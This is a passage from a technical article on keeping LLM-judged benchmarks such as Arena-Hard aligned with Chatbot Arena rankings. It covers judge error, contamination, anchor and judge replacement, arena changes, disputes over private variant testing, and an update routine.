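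More prompts would not have removed those errors. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues increased the number of prompts from 50 to 750, the all-pairs rankings became more stable, but their average agreement with Arena hardly changed. Most of the disagreement must therefore have a consistent cause, such as the judges' preferences or a mismatch between the benchmark and the leaderboard.

The choice of judge matters, since tau varied by 0.18 between judges that saw the same answers. The hard and creative prompts were also a poor match for the overall Text leaderboard. The judges' rankings had no style control, while the Arena ratings probably did.

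In the 2024 results for Arena-Hard, matching both the kind of prompt and the style correction reduced the share of reversed pairs from 10 to 3 percent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judges reversed 24 to 33 percent, so mismatches with roughly the same effect would explain only a minor part of those reversals. The effect could be larger in their test, since a small distortion reverses more pairs when models are closely matched. Comparing the judges' verdicts with Arena's ratings for hard prompts, with and without style control, would help separate these causes.

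The arena's own ratings contain errors too. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the Bradley-Terry model to confirm that the order has changed. In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model.

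The two votes were deliberately chosen as a worst case, and losing two random votes would almost never have that effect. The result shows that the leader's margin was tiny, but not that the whole ranking was fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues also found that rankings from judge models weren't consistently more or less sensitive than rankings from human votes, so a developer can't avoid the problem by replacing voters with a judge.

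Sampling error in the votes has little effect on a correlation across a broad field of models, because most ratings are uncertain by only a few points. It matters much more among the September top ten, where it could account for about 40 percent of the variance in ratings, based on the published intervals, so even a perfect prediction of the models' true strengths would not have reproduced that order exactly.

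Voters may also change between the benchmark's last check and the new model's release. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies verdicts on fixed model versions over many months and argues that Arena's voters have raised their standards. Higher standards alone need not change the ranking, because stricter voters could still prefer the same answer in each pair. The ranking would change if voters began to value different qualities, and a judge calibrated on old votes would not reflect that change.

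### Decisions a prediction can support

The best-tested method's estimates are off by an average of 18 points. If voters would rate a model at 1,500 on the September list, an estimate 18 points too high would make it appear first by 11 points, while one 18 points too low would make it appear level with GLM-5.3-max in 20th place.

The method also tends to underrate the strongest models, by 24 points on average, which makes the problem worse for a model that might lead the arena. An error of that size would lower the September leader's rating from 1,507 to 1,483, which was again about 20th place.

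The order of two models is easier to predict when their ratings are further apart. Suppose the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 22 points and no bias, and a developer compares a new model with a rival whose rating is already well established. The estimate will rank the two models correctly about 59 percent of the time if they are 5 points apart, 75 percent at 15 points and 97 percent at 40. The developer would need an estimated lead of about 36 points to be 95 percent confident that the new model is ahead. On Arena's Text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, only 15 points separated first place from third.

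A prediction can therefore place a model in a broad tier. If each tier is 100 points wide, a model in the middle of one will get the right tier about 98 percent of the time. For a model 10 points from a boundary, the chance is only about two in three, so the developer should report the tiers on both sides.

A predicted rank should also be given as a range. Zhou and colleagues test the new model against each old one and count how many are clearly stronger and how many clearly weaker, after correcting for the number of tests. With 19 old models, of which four are clearly stronger and nine clearly weaker, the new model's rank lies between fifth and eleventh. This range is more informative than a single predicted place of eighth because it shows which models the evidence can't clearly place above or below the new one.

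Benchmarks also help detect regressions, where a new checkpoint is worse than the previous one. The two checkpoints often write in a similar style, so much of the judge's bias affects both equally and cancels in the comparison. The bias may no longer cancel if the new checkpoint writes much longer answers. With 500 direct comparisons, a drop of 50 Elo points would be distinguishable from chance, while a drop of 10 could easily be noise.

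The precision the developer needs also depends on the leaderboard. In the same September tables, the top ten web development models ranged from 1,797 to 1,625 points, and second place was 74 points ahead of third. An error of 18 points would rarely have confused the top two with the rest. But Kargi and Salinas tested their method on text conversations, so a developer would first have to measure its error on web development votes.

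### Agreement between arenas

An accurate prediction of one arena's ranking may not describe what other users want. Scale AI's Showdown, for example, recruits voters differently from Arena. Registered users of the company's chat application talk to a model of their choice, and the application sometimes offers them a second answer from another model. The models' names stay hidden until the user votes, and the conversation then continues from the preferred answer.

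Most of these conversations are everyday questions, small talk and writing. Coding makes up 12.4 percent of the prompts and reasoning 4.0 percent. About 65 percent of prompts are in English, 89 percent of users have a college degree, and the median age is 31. Around 60 percent of participants took part in three battles or fewer.

A benchmark of hard prompts can rank models very differently from Showdown's users. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found o3 the strongest of 22 models, including GPT-4.1. But on Showdown's leaderboard of 20 September 2025, GPT-4.1 had 1,068.5 points and o3 had 1,025.0, with intervals that did not overlap. Formatting may partly explain the difference, since o3 often returned plain text and Showdown's users liked Markdown. However, the leaderboard already included a correction for formatting, and o3 still ranked ninth or lower among 13 models.

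Even two versions of the same model can swap ranks depending on the mix of prompts. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, which is lengthy reasoning before answering. Thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones, and difficult prompts were too rare on Showdown to affect the overall result much. An arena with more difficult prompts could favour the thinking version.

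Measuring agreement between arenas directly requires models that both arenas rated at about the same time, with the same style correction. Public data contain few such models. Lushtaku and colleagues' software includes three releases of Arena votes and one from ComparIA, and only one model appears in all four. Showdown lists only 13 models, which would be too few for a precise correlation even if Arena had rated all of them.

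The ComparIA results above are indirect evidence, because they show how the same judges perform with different voters. Rho fell to between 0.66 and 0.79, although ComparIA has 116 models. The rule for converting judges' marks into win probabilities carried over well for the five judges that weren't Qwen models, with an average error of 32.3 points under the old rule and 32.0 after refitting. The error margins did not carry over, as intervals meant to cover 90 percent of human ratings covered 82 percent. Kargi and Salinas raised coverage to 95 percent by recalculating the intervals from French votes.

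Developers may also train their models to suit one arena's voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines whether unequal access to Arena's data lets some developers do this. Such a model could rank high on Arena but be less popular elsewhere, and a benchmark built from Arena's prompts might reward the same tuning. Before relying on a benchmark for a different audience, a developer should check it against votes from that audience, even if only a few hundred are available.

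## Updating the benchmark as prompts leak and models improve

A benchmark that predicts an arena's ranking well at release will usually predict it less well a year or two later, even if nobody edits it. Developers train new models on its prompts or similar ones, and the models become much stronger than the anchor. The company that runs the judge model may update or withdraw it. The arena also changes its interface and attracts different users, which changes the ranking the benchmark is meant to predict.

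Arena-Hard is exposed to all four problems. LMSYS (2024) introduced it with a comparison table that listed "Frequent Updates" for Arena-Hard and "Static" for MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The next version, 2.0, came out about a year later, in spring 2025.

### What changed in Arena-Hard 2.0

| | Version 0.1 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 hard | 500 hard, 250 creative writing |
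| Anchor | GPT-4 from March 2023 | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 by default, Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard |

Scores from the two versions can't be compared, because version 2.0 uses different prompts and much stronger anchors. Lushtaku and colleagues ran eight open models on both versions with the same judge, Gemma 4 31B. Qwen3.5-9B's win rate fell from 81 percent on version 0.1 to 50 percent on version 2.0, and Olmo-3-7B-Think's fell from 53 to 15 percent.

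Some scores within version 2.0 are not comparable either. The hard and creative parts have different anchors, so a model that scores 60 percent on one and 50 percent on the other isn't necessarily better at the one with the higher score. Scores given by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges are on different scales, because changing the judge can move a model several places. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that their scores don't match any official leaderboard, because their judge uses a different verdict format.

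The often-quoted 98.6 percent correlation with Arena comes from version 0.1, with its original judge and anchor and the models of early 2024, so a developer using version 2.0 has to measure agreement again.

### Prompts in the training data

Arena-Hard's first prompts have been public since April 2024, so any model trained since then may have seen them. A developer can also prepare for the benchmark without using these prompts, by training on others from the same source.

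*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, measured how much this helps. Cohere has entered its own models on Arena. The researchers trained three versions of one 7-billion-parameter base model for the same number of steps. Arena battles supplied 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples, and Cohere's own instruction data supplied the rest. The team then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

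The three models won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of comparisons. The paper's best-known claim comes from the third figure, which is 112 percent higher than the first. The gain is about 204 Elo points, and the first 30 percent of arena data accounts for three quarters of it.

Scores on the MMLU exam were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, and the paper concludes that the gains were specific to arena-style prompts. MMLU is a weak check on this because it mostly tests knowledge, so a model could become much better at conversation without improving on it.

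Arena replied that the experiment used a static benchmark with a judge model and no human votes, which is "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The objection is fair, because the paper cites the 98.6 percent correlation to connect the benchmark with the arena, but its experiment used a different judge and opponent. Even a high correlation among finished models doesn't guarantee that raising a model's benchmark score through training will also win it more votes.

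However, the objection raises a problem for Arena-Hard, which the same team built to predict Arena's rankings. If voters would not prefer the tuned models, a developer can gain 200 points on the benchmark without making a model that voters like more. If voters would prefer them, then arena data does give developers an advantage on the arena, as the paper claims. A small vote between the first and third models would settle this. If the full gain carried over, voters would prefer the third model in about 76 percent of battles, and 50 votes would probably be enough to distinguish that from an even split.

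Arena prompts also repeat, so last month's traffic helps developers prepare for next month's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models had received from the arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by 20 percent on average. In January, 7.3 percent of the December prompts appeared again word for word, or 9 percent counting near-duplicates. Arena limits the weight of heavily repeated prompts in its ratings, but a developer who draws a new test set from arena traffic should remove prompts that closely match published ones.

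Access to this traffic is uneven. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of arena data and Google 19.2 percent. Arena objected to the paper's figure of under 9 percent for open models and gave 40.9 percent instead. Most of that gap comes from definitions, since the paper counts fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones, whose weights are public but whose training data may not be. The paper's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6 percent.

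To detect contamination, a developer can compare scores on the public prompts with scores on a hidden set of the same kind. Suppose most models do equally well on both, but a new model wins 62 percent on the public set and 54 percent on the hidden one, a gap of 57 Elo points. With 500 prompts in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 44 points, so the public score is suspect. Detecting a smaller gap requires more prompts or a pattern across several models, such as a gap that appears only in models released after the prompts became public.

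Judged benchmarks have also been gamed with uninformative answers, so it is worth reading some of the winning answers before trusting a surprising score.

### An anchor that falls behind

An outdated anchor is easy to notice because win rates approach 100 percent. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model by 2026 standards, yet it beats version 0.1's anchor four times out of five. A leading model of late 2026 would probably win nearly every comparison. At a 97 percent win rate, 500 comparisons determine a model's rating only to within about ±90 Elo points, compared with ±30 at a 50 percent win rate.

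Replacing the anchor once the candidates of interest win about 80 percent of their comparisons with it keeps that uncertainty below 40 points. The new anchor should be a mid-strength model among those the benchmark now has to rank. The developer then runs the old anchor against the new one as an ordinary candidate.

Benchmarks usually store the anchor's answers as text, so an anchor stays usable after its maker withdraws the model. But a withdrawn model can't answer new prompts. A developer who plans to add prompts later should write them early and collect the anchor's answers while the model is still available.

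### A judge that changes or disappears

The judge has to read every new candidate's answers, so it can't be stored as text in the same way. Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, the original judge of m-Arena-Hard, a translation of Arena-Hard's prompts into 23 languages. A company may also update a hosted model without changing its name, so that scores from before and after the update look comparable when they are not.

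A developer can detect a silent update to the judge by having it re-judge a fixed set of old battles. If an unchanged judge reverses 5 percent of its verdicts when it judges the same answers twice, the developer should expect about 10 reversals in 200 battles, and 25 would be strong evidence that the judge had changed. The developer should also check which models gained, since a few reversals that all favour one model family can matter more than many scattered ones.

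An open-weight judge avoids most of this because the developer can keep a copy. Results may still vary slightly between runs, since some calculations on graphics processors don't give exactly the same result each time.

When the judge changes, the safest remedy is to check the new one against human votes and then have it judge all the stored answers again. This is often affordable. Judging 40 models on 750 prompts in both presentation orders takes 60,000 judgments, which would cost about $15 at the 25 cents per thousand that Lushtaku and colleagues report for Gemma 4 31B. Long answers would raise the price.

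### An arena that changes

Ratings can change even when the models stay the same. On 27 May 2025, LMArena launched an interface that let users ask a follow-up question after voting. Two newly drawn models then answer, and both see the previous winner's answer as part of the conversation. After a tie, each new model sees the earlier answer from its own side of the comparison.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examined votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025 to see what difference this made. About 70 percent of votes were the first in their session. Counting the later votes too lowered the ratings of all the Gemini models, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B A22B, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

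The drop seems to depend partly on which model wrote the earlier answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell much less between the first and second votes when the earlier winning answer also came from a Gemini model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell even less. The same comparison gave mixed results for OpenAI's models. These data are observational, and sessions that continue past one vote may differ in other ways, such as their subject. But the data fit the same-maker advantage that Arena began correcting for in 2026.

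Arena-Hard's prompts have no earlier conversation, so developers should, where possible, compare its scores with ratings based only on the first vote in each session. LMArena released 140,000 conversations with the position of each vote in its session, so developers can calculate these ratings. The analysis found that the effects of style on votes had stayed fairly stable, so the style correction probably needs updating less often.

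The mix of prompts has also changed. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. Over that period, the share of Arena's traffic that an English-only benchmark covered fell from about three quarters to little more than half.

### The Hard and Expert categories

A developer can reduce the mismatch by predicting rankings in an Arena category that resembles the benchmark. For Arena-Hard, the natural choice is the Hard category. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) defines it using the same seven qualities as BenchBuilder and includes prompts that have at least six. The category's ranking is still based on human votes, and a language model is used only to label the prompts.

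The hard-prompt category grew from about 20 percent of prompts in May 2024 to 37 percent on the new interface in 2025. Some of this growth comes from LMArena replacing Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3 as the model that assigns categories. On LMArena's test set, Llama 3 70B found 48.7 percent of the hard prompts, and 77.2 percent of the prompts it labelled hard were correctly labelled. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 were 59.9 and 79.1 percent. DeepSeek-V3 would therefore label about 1.2 times as many prompts as hard from the same traffic, which would raise the share from 20 percent to 24. The rest of the increase must have other causes, such as users asking harder questions.

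In November 2025, Arena added an Expert category for more specific prompts that need deeper reasoning. It includes only 5.5 percent of prompts and, according to Arena, separates models more sharply. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which compares 139 models on expert and general prompts, recommends the category for telling the best models apart.

As models improve, a benchmark may need expert prompts to distinguish the best ones, but Expert ratings are less precise because they use only 5.5 percent of the votes. Their confidence intervals are about four times as wide, so a model with an overall interval of ±3 points would have about ±13 in Expert, compared with about ±5 in Hard. Wider gaps between models may offset some of this imprecision. A benchmark built from expert prompts should be tested against the Expert leaderboard first, but good agreement there doesn't establish that it predicts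 the overall leaderboard.

### Separating changes in the arena from faults in the benchmark

When agreement falls, the developer needs to know whether the benchmark has become less accurate or the arena has changed. Arena has published the full history of its leaderboards, so the developer can compare the same models' benchmark scores with an old leaderboard and with the current one. If agreement is high with the old leaderboard and low with the current one, the arena has changed, and the benchmark probably needs a new mix of prompts. If agreement is equally good with both and poor only for newer models, contamination, the anchor and the judge are more likely causes.

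This test should use only models that still take part in battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in them, so their ratings depend on older prompts. In the paper's simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, reordered the final ranking.

Differences between current models' ratings are a safer target than rating levels, which depend on the model used to anchor the scale. In its July 2025 analysis, LMArena fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points to put ratings from different periods on one scale. If Mixtral did worse on newer prompts, every other model's rating would rise even if none of them had improved.

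Arena may also change which votes count towards a model's rating. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. A developer should therefore save a copy of the exact leaderboard used for each check.

### Publishing only the best variant

A benchmark can also appear to fail because the published arena score is too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies tested many private variants of a model on the arena before choosing which to release. It identified 27 variants from Meta, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories on the arena between January and March 2025.

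Arena answered that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. Both accounts can be true, since a policy open to every developer can still mostly benefit the companies with the most models to test.

The main dispute is over how much a developer gains. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and chance in the votes adds an error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both are normally distributed, the best measured score among $N$ variants will exceed the average variant's true rating by about

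$$m_N\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. A fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the excess is a real advantage of the chosen variant, and the rest is luck.

If the variants are identical, the whole gain from picking the best one is luck. After 3,000 votes each, $\sigma$ is about 6 Elo points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. Arena's own simulation of this case gave 11 points. The paper reports much larger gains from its simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. In its technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena pointed out that such results depend entirely on the spread the researchers assumed. Arena is right about this, and also that the part of the gain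 due to luck fades as new votes arrive.

The paper also reports a real test, in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069 on Arena, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who can publish either score will publish the higher one, so the noise no longer averages out.

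Real differences between variants can matter more than luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants with $\tau = 15$, and each gets 1,000 votes, so that $\sigma$ is about 11. The winner's measured score will be about 37 points above the average variant's true rating, with about 24 of those points real and 13 due to luck. At first, a benchmark that predicted the chosen variant's true rating perfectly would seem 13 points too low, and one that predicted the average variant's true rating would seem 37 points too low.

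Arena regards the real part of the gain as a benefit, because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. But the chosen variant is the one Arena's voters like best, and part of its advantage may disappear with other users. A company that tests only one variant also misses this gain, even if its models are just as good on average.

Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the test votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to the first 1,000 would reduce the part of the score due to luck in the example from 13 points to about 4. Developers who check a benchmark against Arena should leave out preliminary scores, because including them would make the benchmark seem to underrate models from the companies that test the most variants.

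### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, the Arena score for Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick came from a different version of the model than the one Meta had released. In a statement on 8 April, LMArena criticised Meta for not making clear enough that the tested model, listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a special version tuned to appeal to human voters (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the released version to the arena and said it was updating its policies.

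A developer who ran a benchmark on the released model and compared the result with the first Arena score would have been comparing two different models, so even a good benchmark's prediction could have looked badly wrong. The mismatch could also go unnoticed for a while because the two versions had similar names.

Arena's April 2026 policy requires the developer of a model tested before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be tested again. Even so, anyone checking a benchmark against Arena should record the full model identifier and settings used for both.

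### An update routine

The developer first collects new prompts and splits them at random into a public set and a hidden set. The random split gives both sets the same mix of subjects and difficulty, so a later gap in scores points to contamination. Other people can inspect the public set and reproduce results on it. The hidden set leaks a little each time the developer sends it to another company's model, so it is best kept for important comparisons and for judges that run on the developer's own computers. With each new version, the developer can publish the old hidden set and replace it with a new one.

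The next step is to run a group of models on both the old and new versions with the same judge to estimate how far the scale has moved. The following table shows this comparison for four of the models that Lushtaku and colleagues tested, with their win rates converted to Elo points.

| Model | Version 0.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 50% | 252 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 53% | 15% | 322 |
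| Olmo-3-7B | 51% | 13% | 337 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 24% | 4% | 352 |

If a stronger anchor were the only change, every model would drop by the same amount, apart from chance. The average drop is 316 points, but the individual drops vary by 100. A prediction based only on the last three models and Qwen's old score would have given Qwen 38 percent on version 2.0, but it won 50 percent. Each drop is uncertain by at least 40 points, so chance explains some of the variation, but the new prompts probably also suited Qwen better.

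With the spread in this table, increasing the number of overlapping models from four to sixteen cuts the standard error of the average from 22 points to 11. The overlapping models should cover the full range of strength, and the hard and creative parts need separate links because their anchors differ. Even a precise average doesn't show how a particular old model would have done on the new prompts, so it is better to rerun every model that is still available and use the link only for the rest.

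Developers should also record how they produced each score. Lushtaku and colleagues' software saves the judge's name, all settings, the software versions and the exact command. It also saves hashes of the judge's instructions and the list of prompts, so any later change to either is detectable. For a hosted judge, developers should add the dated model version and the result of the latest check on stored battles. They should give the benchmark a new version number whenever they change the prompts, anchor or judge.

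The developer should also write a rule for retiring prompts before seeing which models the rule would help. The rule should cover prompts that have appeared in training data, prompts unlike anything arena users still ask, and prompts that no longer separate models. If 19 of the last 20 models get the same verdict against the anchor, for example, the prompt distinguishes only one in ten pairs of those models. The developer should try such a prompt with a newer anchor before dropping it, since the anchor may be the problem.

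Maintainers should not retire a prompt just because the benchmark matches the arena better without it. With 750 prompts and about 20 rated models, some subset of the prompts will match the current leaderboard almost perfectly by luck, and that subset may predict the next model's rank no better than the full set does.
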